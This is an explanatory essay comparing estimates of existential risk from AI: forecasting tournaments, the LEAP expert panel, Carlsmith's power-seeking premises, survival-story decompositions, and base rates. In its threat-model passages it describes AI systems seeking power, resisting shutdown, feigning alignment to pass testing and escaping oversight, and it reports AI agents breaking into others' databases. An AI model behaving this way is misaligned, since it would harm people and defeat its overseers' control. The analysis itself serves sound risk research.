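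### What sceptics and worried forecasters disagree about

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people who already disagreed strongly and had them work only on AI risk for eight weeks. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 domain experts, suggested by staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. (Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their time and money, and many work on AI risk.) The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

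*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports how sceptics and a concerned group changed their estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public began giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

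Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not explain the gap. Different expectations for the next few years also explain little of it. Participants searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

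A worked example from the study shows why even a good crux does little to resolve the disagreement. Suppose a concerned participant starts at 25% and a sceptic at 1%, and each picks the question they would learn most from. The concerned participant expects a 20% chance that the answer lowers their estimate to 6.2% and an 80% chance that it raises it to 29.7%. The sceptic expects a 20% chance of rising to 3.4% and an 80% chance of falling to 0.4%. These questions are informative by the study's standards, but no combination of answers would make the two estimates agree. The groups also tended to choose different questions, with concerned participants asking how alignment research would go and sceptics asking whether lethal technologies would appear or an AI would actually seek power.

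Both groups thought AI would probably exceed people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed mostly about later events, including how long AI would then take to go far beyond human ability in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

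The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy, and the concerned group gave 40%. This question covered many more outcomes than the one about 2100, which partly explains why the sceptics' figure was so much higher than their earlier 0.12%. The sceptics did see AI as a danger, but they thought it was far in the future, and some found even their own low figures worrying. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

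The two groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that humans had driven many less intelligent species extinct. Forecasters can hardly settle this disagreement with questions that resolve by 2030.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

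Participants in the 2022 tournament made their final forecasts a month before ChatGPT's release. FRI now collects new forecasts through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of roughly monthly surveys. The organisers weight the four professions equally and limit people affiliated with effective altruism to 15% of the total so that no one group dominates.

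The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' median probabilities of a global catastrophe caused by AI under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both thinking and physical tasks. The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

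| AI-related global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates cover any catastrophe that meets LEAP's threshold of more than 800 million deaths, not just extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts thought extinction about a quarter as likely as catastrophe, and the superforecasters thought it a little under a fifth as likely. If those ratios still held, the 10% would correspond to an extinction risk of about 2%. Another expert panel could sound much more alarmed because its threshold was far lower. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported a 20% chance within five years of an AI catastrophe, defined as at least a million deaths.

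Panellists generally agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would prompt governments to act before 10% of humanity died. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one.

Without assuming slow or rapid AI progress, experts put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In 2025, the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%, leaving 49% for moderate progress. With those weights, the 2% estimate for 2050 implies a risk of about 1.2% under moderate progress, hardly more than under slow progress. Someone who gave the rapid scenario an 80% chance, and put the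 risk at 1.1% otherwise, would get an overall risk of 4.2% by 2050.

This calculation is rough, because averaging medians does not generally give the overall median, and the weights are doubtful. The 2025 survey asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for the state of AI, so someone sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a tenth of the panel to call it rapid. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a critic objected that FRI had also reported the figures as probabilities of the scenarios, even though the best-matching scenario may still be a poor match. FRI agreed to correct this.

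AI has progressed faster than in the slow scenario. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the main tiers of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems.

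Panellists had begun to revise their views before then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey from April and May, found that both groups expected AI to have more impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and that the superforecasters had moved further. Their revised forecasts still lagged behind AI progress. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, but METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had even closed. By November, some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026).

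This doesn't show that the rapid scenario has arrived, because that scenario also requires AI to equal the best humans at physical work, and success in mathematics and software is poor evidence of that. But the bottom row of the table deserves much more weight in late 2026 than the experts gave it in 2025.

### Superforecasters or specialists

Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a US government forecasting tournament on world events. AI specialists have no comparable record. A struggle between humans and AI would involve armies, governments and supply chains, and people who build language models have no special knowledge of those. Superforecasters are also less likely to have come to the subject because it frightened them. In the 2022 tournament, 9% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 42% of the experts. In LEAP's ninth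 survey, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62%, so superforecasters are not simply optimists. Their distrust of long theoretical arguments is reasonable, because every step in such an argument can sound plausible while the conclusion remains improbable.

Specialists can reply that this record comes from the wrong subject. Forecasters can look up how often coups succeed, but they have no past cases of superhuman AI to count. The assumption that the world changes slowly works well in geopolitics but failed badly on AI. One superforecaster who took part in the 2022 tournament recalled that many colleagues dismissed recent progress as the same hype that had disappointed people before. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found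 the same problem in other forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated the following 18 months of progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. The tournament also gave no general reason to defer to superforecasters, since they were about as accurate overall as experts were in their own fields.

The specialists have the stronger case on how fast AI will improve, but speed accounts for only part of the disagreement about extinction. In the survey after the tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI was about nine times the superforecasters', and still six times as high when everyone assumed AGI by 2070. Neither group has a track record of predicting whether very capable AI would kill everyone.

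Someone who cannot choose between the superforecasters and the specialists can average their 2022 medians. Equal weights give a 1.7% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. If the specialists get only a fifth of the weight, the average is still 0.9%, more than twice the superforecasters' median, because the specialists' median is so much higher.

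## Estimates built from a chain of steps

Anyone who shares the superforecasters' distrust of long arguments about AI can write down the steps of such an argument, give each a probability and multiply them. The result is only as reliable as those probabilities, but people who disagree about the total can at least find the step they disagree about.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. It concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and has a reasonably accurate model of what it could gain from power over people. Money, computers and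 influence are useful for almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to acquire them and to resist anyone who tried to stop it.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if all earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
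| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Serious damage: some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
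| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility came from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he did not defend in the report. He thought planning and strategic awareness would be useful for many tasks, or might emerge in sophisticated systems whether or not anyone wanted them. He gave a 20% chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems would do those tasks instead.

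Carlsmith was least sure how hard alignment would be. Developers select systems that behave well in training, but don't directly control or understand those systems' goals, and he expected this to make a fully aligned system very hard to build. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and developers can limit what it can do and monitor it. Testing should also expose many dangerous systems before anyone deploys them. A system might pass by pretending to be aligned, but it would have to care about being deployed and go undetected by people looking for this. Carlsmith could not tell how common that would be.

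If alignment proves that difficult, somebody is probably building dangerous but tempting systems, and he expected the least careful companies and governments to use them. But he also expected smaller accidents to alert people first, and he thought $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was far short of the defeat of all humanity. The 95% for the last premise is a judgement about the value of a future without human control, not the probability that everyone would die.

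Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit the premises. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Faster AI progress could account for most of that rise. If we treat feasibility and incentives as certain, which is close to reasonable in late 2026, his other four figures give 9.9%.

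### The same premises in other hands

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the argument, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects twelve of them. The overall estimates range from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their median is just under 3% and their mean is about 17%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to assess the same premises. The table compares their final medians with the answers of Carlsmith and three reviewers: the researcher Ben Garfinkel, Neel Nanda and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

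| | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Nanda | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 30% | 65% | 77% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 15% | 70% | 75% | 58% |
| Serious damage | 65% | 50% | 63% | 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 30% | 64% | 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.4% | 9.0% | 43.5% | 0.2% |
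| Overall estimate given | 5% | 0.4% | 9% | 65% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people would be able to build APS systems, want to build them, and find aligned ones much harder to build than misaligned ones. But the product of all their estimates is about 25 times lower than his, mostly because they thought disempowerment was one-eighth as likely once the damage had passed $1 trillion. Their figures imply a 10% chance of that much damage by 2070, with a recovery in almost every case.

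The forecasters also gave only a 40% probability to the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regarded this as largely a question of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product only to 0.5%.

More research on how AI systems form goals would therefore do little to narrow the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters'. Evidence on how well governments and companies contain a rogue system once it has started doing harm would help more. Thorstad's tiny estimate depends on different premises, since he assigned 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment.

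### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. The three philosophers ask how humanity might survive, and describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, because the science is too hard.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
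- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Writing T, C, A and O for the failure of each story in turn,

P(destruction) = P(T) × P(C given T) × P(A given T and C) × P(O given T, C and A).

If every story has a 10% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, destruction has a probability of 0.9⁴, or 66%. With a 50% chance for each story the answer is 6.25%, and with 90% it is 0.01%. The pessimist thinks each failure nine times as likely as the optimist does, and ends up 6,561 times as worried. For someone who puts each story's chance between 5% and 25%, the range is 32% to 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower figure, which would require a fifth story.)

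Cappelen and colleagues think all four survival stories face serious obstacles. The amount of money and talent going into AI makes a technical plateau doubtful. A ban needs worldwide agreement, even though each country gains by continuing development. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources, and may have reason to resist people who plan to control them. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time, including repeated periods when AI abilities advance faster than safety methods. Even someone who sees an 80% chance that either a technical plateau or a ban will prevent extinction must put the chance of survival through alignment or oversight, if neither does, at 75% or more to keep the total risk no higher than 5%.

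These totals are not comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. They cover the next few thousand years rather than the period to 2070, and the philosophers' definition of "destruction" includes a future in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices.

The arithmetic, however, has the same form as Carlsmith's. The technical plateau story fails roughly when APS systems become feasible, and the cultural plateau story fails roughly when people build them. If we treat Carlsmith's third and fourth premises as the failure of alignment and his last two as the failure of oversight, his figures become 65%, 80%, 26% and 38%, and the product is still 5.1%. A coherent person would get the same answer from either list. The survival stories help because real people are less coherent, and someone who finds every story of destruction far-fetched may find it just as hard to defend a particular story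 of survival.

In a reply to the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the two methods err in opposite directions. A list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk because it may leave some out. One neglected story is that many superhuman systems with different aims stop each other from taking over. An argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound because it covers only some of the routes to catastrophe. Dung suggests using both methods and treating a lower bound above the upper bound as proof of a mistake. For example, nobody can consistently put the risk from power-seeking AI at 10% and also give each of the four survival stories an even chance, if both calculations are about the same outcome.

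Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend missed the party for a reason not on it. This comparison makes their method seem more reliable than it is, because we can list the usual reasons for missing a party from long experience, which we don't have with superhuman AI.

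Adding a fifth entry for "other survival stories" does not help much either. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much the answer then depends on guesswork. Giving the unknown stories an even chance as a group cuts the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%, but if there are four of them, each with an even chance, the risk is 0.4%. Both bounds also hold only if the probabilities behind them are right, so neither is a bound in the mathematical sense.

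### Several routes at once

Engineers who study accidents in nuclear plants and aircraft often draw a fault tree, with the accident at the top and its possible causes underneath, joined by gates. An "and" gate requires all the causes to occur, so the engineer multiplies their conditional probabilities, while an "or" gate requires at least one. Carlsmith's argument is a single "and" gate with six inputs. A complete tree would put it under an "or" gate, beside routes to catastrophe that don't require a power-seeking system, such as a government using obedient AI to seize permanent control.

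The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project extends this approach by mapping the main disagreements about AI risk as a network of linked questions, so that a user can change one answer and see how it affects the rest. One member of the project advises starting with the decision and working out how high the probability would have to be to change it. For example, a donor who would fund the same work whether the probability was 5% or 20% doesn't need to decide which estimate is right.

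A large diagram can still give a misleading estimate if its branches overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish misaligned systems acting on their own, harmful use by people, failures inside organisations and competition that pushes developers to deploy too early. They argue that these routes interact and share weaknesses. Suppose each has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. Adding them gives 20%. If they are independent, the total is 18.5%, because simple addition counts some catastrophes more than once. If one weakness, such as a government unable to intervene, makes all four routes succeed or fail together, the total could be as low as 5%.

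Sienicki and Sienicki also reject using one formula for every route to extinction. Autonomy matters a great deal if a system is pursuing its own goal but may hardly matter if a person is using it as a weapon, so a low probability of autonomy should not reduce the estimate for misuse. They divide a disaster into stages (its start, its spread, the failure to stop it and the failure to recover) and ask for evidence at each one. An AI's ability to do serious damage is evidence about the early stages, but it is little evidence about whether civilisation could recover. They give no probability of extinction, so their analysis is more useful for finding gaps in other people's estimates than for choosing among them.

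### Whether more steps mean a lower answer

Soares and Kokotajlo both objected that an argument with many premises tends to produce a low probability, a problem critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to say 98% about anything in the distant future, so adding even a nearly certain premise lowers the total. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80% will give at most 51% to a conclusion that depends on three premises, 26% with six and 7% with twelve.

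The same problem arises when survival is divided into steps. Soares thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right, and Eli Lifland, another reviewer, made a similar complaint. Suppose humanity survives only if six things all go well, among them a working alignment method and its adoption by every important developer. A person who gives each of these 80% gets a 26% chance of survival and a 74% chance of disaster. If the same person, equally cautious about high probabilities, had instead divided disaster into six steps, they would have put the risk at 26%.

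In the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Rob Bensinger argued that a 5% risk means being 95% sure that no such disaster will happen, which he thought was far too confident. He considered 5% as bold a claim as 95%. Another commenter replied that the two are not symmetrical, because most events as specific as an AI takeover never happen. That is a fair reason to start with a low estimate, but it becomes weaker as the early premises come true.

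Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and replied that a short argument can hide necessary steps, and that a bias in one method does not show that another is better. A forecaster in the discussion added that splitting up a question often improves accuracy, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. As he admitted, this is weak support, because he was already used to the six-premise version and had tried to keep his figures consistent.

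The reviews offer a little evidence for the critics' view, because people who judged the total risk separately put it higher than the product of their steps. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their medians, although part of that gap may arise because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Nine other reviewers gave totals close to their products, most likely because they had multiplied to get them. A mismatch shows only that the steps and the total are inconsistent, and either could be wrong. It is better to estimate both and work out why they differ than to trust one of them.

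### Steps with a shared cause

The more serious danger is treating the steps as independent. If an argument has six independent steps, each with a 60% chance of being true, the conclusion has a probability of 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

Now suppose all six steps depend on how competently governments and AI companies behave. Each step has a 90% chance if they are incompetent and a 30% chance if they are competent. The two cases are equally likely, so each step on its own still has a 60% chance. But the probability of the conclusion is now the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, which is 26.6%.

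Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same result if a person works each one out properly. Once the first step has happened, incompetence is three times as likely as competence, so the second step has a 75% chance. The later steps have chances of 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, because each failure is more evidence of incompetence. A person who gives 60% for every step multiplies correctly but gets less than a fifth of the true probability.

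Carlsmith made each premise conditional on the earlier ones, so his formula allows for shared causes. It is unclear whether he or anyone else can fully imagine a world in which those earlier premises have come true. By the time AI has done $1 trillion of damage, people will have missed or ignored many warnings, and a forecaster who imagines today's institutions responding without that history will put the chance of disempowerment too low. This may explain part of the superforecasters' 5%, though they could reasonably reply that such a large disaster would change how governments behave.

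Grossi finds a similar dependence among the survival stories. Some methods of oversight use trustworthy AI to watch other AI, and these are unavailable if alignment has failed. If they make up half of the ways oversight could work, its chance of success falls from 50% to 25%, and the risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. The risk rises to 10.4% if a ban on research is counted as a crude form of oversight, since a ban is also unavailable by then. The exact numbers depend on how Grossi divides up oversight, but the mistake he warns about is easy to make.

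Strengthening one defence can also weaken another, which is easy to miss when the probabilities are listed separately. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technique that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because no disaster happens, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. In Grossi's example, an attempted ban cuts off funding for research, a powerful system arrives anyway, and the people who have to control it have only outdated methods.

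### The mean and the typical case

Carlsmith was also unsure that 40% was the right figure for alignment difficulty, or 65% for serious damage. Froolow, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this kind of uncertainty makes the typical world much safer than the mean estimate suggests.

As an illustration, each of the six steps again has a chance of either 90% or 30%, but this time a separate coin toss decides each one, so there is no shared cause. There are 64 equally likely combinations. The mean risk is back to 4.7%, but the median is 2.0%, and about two-thirds of the combinations have a risk of 2.0% or less. The seven combinations with at least five high values make up only 11% of the cases but contribute more than half of the mean. The result is lopsided because each low value cuts the product to a third of what a high value would give, so the product is large only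 when nearly every value is high.

None of this lowers the mean. A person who does not know which combination is real should average over all 64, which still gives a probability of 4.7%. Using the median as the probability would ignore the dangerous combinations, which account for most of the risk. Uncertainty about the inputs can also raise the mean, as when a shared cause raised it to 26.6% without changing the chance of any single step.

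Froolow's point matters more for choosing research. If most of the risk comes from a minority of possible worlds, it is valuable to find out early whether ours is one of them, and a method that works only where alignment is easy removes little of the risk. Reporting a range alongside the mean would help show how concentrated the risk is.

### One forecaster's revision

The blogger Liam Robins put his probability of doom at 3.38% in 2025 and at 17.42% in August 2026. He explains the change in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026). Robins takes eleven reasons for expecting no catastrophe, compiled by the debate-show host Liron Shapira, gives a probability to most of them, and combines the results. He changed three of his answers between the two estimates.

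| Reason to expect no catastrophe | 2025 | 2026 | Total if only this answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% | 37.5% → 42.0% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% | 37.5% → 42.0% |
| People would notice a misaligned AGI and stop it | 20% | 30% | 37.5% → 34.1% |

Robins became more confident that AGI would arrive soon because of the progress of AI agents and their breakthroughs in mathematics. He became less confident that intelligent machines would be good after AI systems took actions that they themselves described as wrong, such as breaking into other organisations' databases. But he became more hopeful that people would stop a dangerous system, because the incidents so far had been survivable but serious enough to get attention. Together these changes raised his total from 37.5% to 42.2%. About nine of those 42 percentage points come from worlds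 in which AI is aligned or otherwise harmless, since he gives even those a 20% chance of ending badly.

These totals are what Robins calls his inside view, meaning his estimate before he allows for other people's opinions. In 2025 he had cut it by more than a factor of ten. He gave superforecasters a weight of 80%, and made further reductions because humanity has always survived so far and because AI developers and officials did not seem alarmed. In 2026 he dropped the further reductions and lowered the superforecasters' weight to 60%. Their median for a global catastrophe from AI by 2050 was 0.88%, so his new figure is

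0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

The new weighting alone would have turned his 2025 total of 37.5% into 15.5%. So about 12 points of the 14-point rise come from his decision to trust his own argument more, and only two from anything he learned about the eleven reasons. The superforecasters were answering a different question, about the death of more than a tenth of humanity, but this hardly matters because their figure adds only half a percentage point.

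Robins calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary and says he could have combined the two estimates on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the logarithms of the two estimates' odds, with the same weights, gives 4.9%.

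## Base rates from history and signals from markets

Robins lowered his 2025 estimate partly because humanity has survived every danger so far. This is a simple form of reference-class forecasting, in which the forecaster finds similar past events, counts how often they ended badly, and adjusts that frequency for whatever is different this time. The hard part with AI is deciding which past events are similar.

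### What superhuman AI resembles

Zach Freitas-Groff considered six classes of events in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which won a second prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI. For each class, he collected several frequencies and used them to estimate how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction within fifty years, how much of the world's resources it would control, or both.

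| Reference class | Extinction: range (mean) | AI control: range (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Species far more capable than earlier ones | 0–67% (6.7%) | near 0–50% (6.0%) |
| Past inventions that could have seemed threatening or transformative | 0.6–6.3% (3.9%) | 1.3–17.8% (13.7%) |
| Products with serious defects | near 0–58.5% (2.3%) | – |
| AI systems so far | 0–0.1% (0.07%) | 34–69% (30.5%) |
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0–0.06% (0.005%) | – |
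| Governments and corporations | – | 4.7–50% (20%) |

(The 30.5% lies outside its own range, an inconsistency in the study.)

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the first class. About half of all species of large animals died out shortly after humans reached them, which suggests a 50% chance of extinction for a species that meets a much more intelligent one. But he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven species of great ape, so the average for a great ape is 6.25%. Averaged over all 450 or so primate species, it is 0.11%. He included all three figures. He gave half of the weight to the assumption that AI would act at the pace of a biological species, at which it would cause almost no extinctions in fifty years, and half to the assumption that it could do as much computation in that time as humanity has in its whole history.

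Dividing by eight or by 450 makes sense only if gorillas and lemurs are evidence about superhuman AI. Someone who thinks the danger begins with human-level planning and technology would count only humans and keep the 50%.

Estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 across the reference classes. The ordinary weighted average is about 4%. The geometric mean, which a few tiny values can pull down sharply, is about 0.03%. The ordinary average is better for a reader who thinks one of the classes is the right comparison but doesn't know which.

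The estimates for AI control were much higher, ranging from 5% to 60%, with means of 16% to 26%. One reason is that a newcomer can take over land and resources without killing everyone who used them. Humans use about half of the world's land, yet most other species still exist. But most of the control figures are shares of resources, not probabilities. A figure of 20% could mean that AI is certain to hold a fifth of the world's resources, which humanity might live with comfortably.

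The size of the gap also depends on which classes went into each average. The two means are almost equal for newly capable species, the only class that compares extinctions with resources taken. Much of the difference comes from governments, corporations and automation, which raise the average for control but have no comparable effect on the average for extinction. US government spending, for example, equals 44% of the economy, but few people would call that a takeover. Freitas-Groff expects the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, to lie somewhere between his two ranges.

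Critics call this method "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep proposing comparisons that favor its view. Freitas-Groff replies that the method at least shows which comparison a person has to rely on to reach their estimate. In his table, a high estimate depends mostly on the comparison with what humans did to other animals.

### Estimating from zero cases

Humanity has never gone extinct, so the observed frequency is zero whatever the reference class. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to get a probability from so little evidence. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts its probability in the next trial at

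(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule assumes that before the first trial every possible rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After n trials without the event, each rate p has a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n such trials at that rate. The weighted average of the rates is 1/(n + 2).

Freitas-Groff used a different starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 1. After n trials with no cases, it gives 1/(2n + 2), roughly half of Laplace's answer when n is large. The table shows the results of both methods for different ways of counting trials. The middle three rows use the numbers of inventions implied by his percentages.

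| What counts as a trial | Trials without extinction | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a superhuman AI | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Inventing something as worrying as the most feared emerging technologies | about 7 | 11% | 6.3% |
| Opening up a new category of threatening invention | 9 | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| Making any single threatening invention | 81 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Living through one year (chance over the next fifty) | 300,000 | 0.017% | 0.008% |

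Laplace's rule gives estimates that differ by a factor of about 3,000, even though the evidence is the same in every row. The 50% in the top row is just the starting assumption, because there have been no trials to change it. In the bottom row, the arrival of superhuman AI counts as just another fifty years of human history. The rows in between are more sensible, but they depend on which inventions Freitas-Groff could imagine causing extinction, and another person would list different ones.

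Nine categories of invention without an extinction are also weak evidence of safety. If each had carried a 20% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 13% chance of surviving all nine. Freitas-Groff still regards his estimates from inventions as roughly an upper bound, because they ignore other evidence, such as how long humans have existed.

### What past survival shows

Humans have been around for roughly 300,000 years. If asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, the chance of surviving this long would have been about 1 in 10 trillion. It would have been 5% with an annual risk of 1 in 100,000, and 74% with 1 in 1 million. The natural risk is therefore probably below 1 in 100,000 a year. Ord's estimates, which Freitas-Groff collects, run from 1 in 200,000 down to 1 in 100 million.

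We can infer very little about AI from these numbers, because surviving the Stone Age is no evidence about dangers that didn't exist then. Even for nuclear weapons, the relevant record is only 81 years long. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, humanity would have had a 44% chance of surviving those years, so survival since 1945 can't rule out a risk that high. Natural disasters such as asteroid impacts also have no goals, whereas an AI with a reason to kill the last survivors could search for them.

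Another problem with using survival as evidence is that only survivors can look back. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, one giving humanity a 95% chance of lasting until now and the other a 5% chance. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the probability of the safer hypothesis rises to 95%. But anyone able to ask the question will find that their species has survived, whichever hypothesis is true. If that means survival is not evidence, the probability stays at 50%. Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right. Some argue that a person's own existence is also evidence and is more likely under the safer hypothesis, which brings the probability back to 95%.

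Some of the evidence about natural extinction risk does not depend on human survival, so survivorship bias matters less there. Humans could have existed to study fossils whether other mammal species typically lasted ten thousand years or ten million. The lifetime of a typical mammal species implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000,000 a year, and that of *Homo erectus* implies slightly less. Ord's central estimate from our own species' record is about 1 in 400,000 a year, so the two kinds of evidence roughly agree. No similar check exists for AI, because we have no evidence from other civilisations that built it.

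### Why nobody can sell a ticket on extinction

Historical frequencies leave out everything people have learned about AI itself, but market prices could include it, because investors who ignore good evidence lose money to those who use it.

Prediction market prices can't be read as probabilities of extinction, as they usually are for other events. Even someone certain that extinction is coming has no reason to pay a cent for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens, because nobody could cash it. A high price can also mislead, because traders have little reason to correct it. Suppose the ticket for extinction by 2100 costs 5 cents, and a trader thinks the true risk is 1%. The trader could buy the opposite ticket for 95 cents and receive $1 at the end of the century, but that return of about 0.07% a year is far less than a government bond normally pays. Markets that use play money don't tie up savings,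 but they still can't reward anyone for being right about extinction.

The bet works better if the pessimist gets the money first. An optimist could hand over $100 today, and the pessimist would pay back $200 in ten years if humanity still exists. If both could otherwise earn 3% a year, the deal favours the pessimist whenever the chance of extinction is above about 33%. This bet is a loan at 7.2% a year. If enough people feared extinction, they would compete for such loans, and interest rates would rise.

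### Interest rates as a forecast

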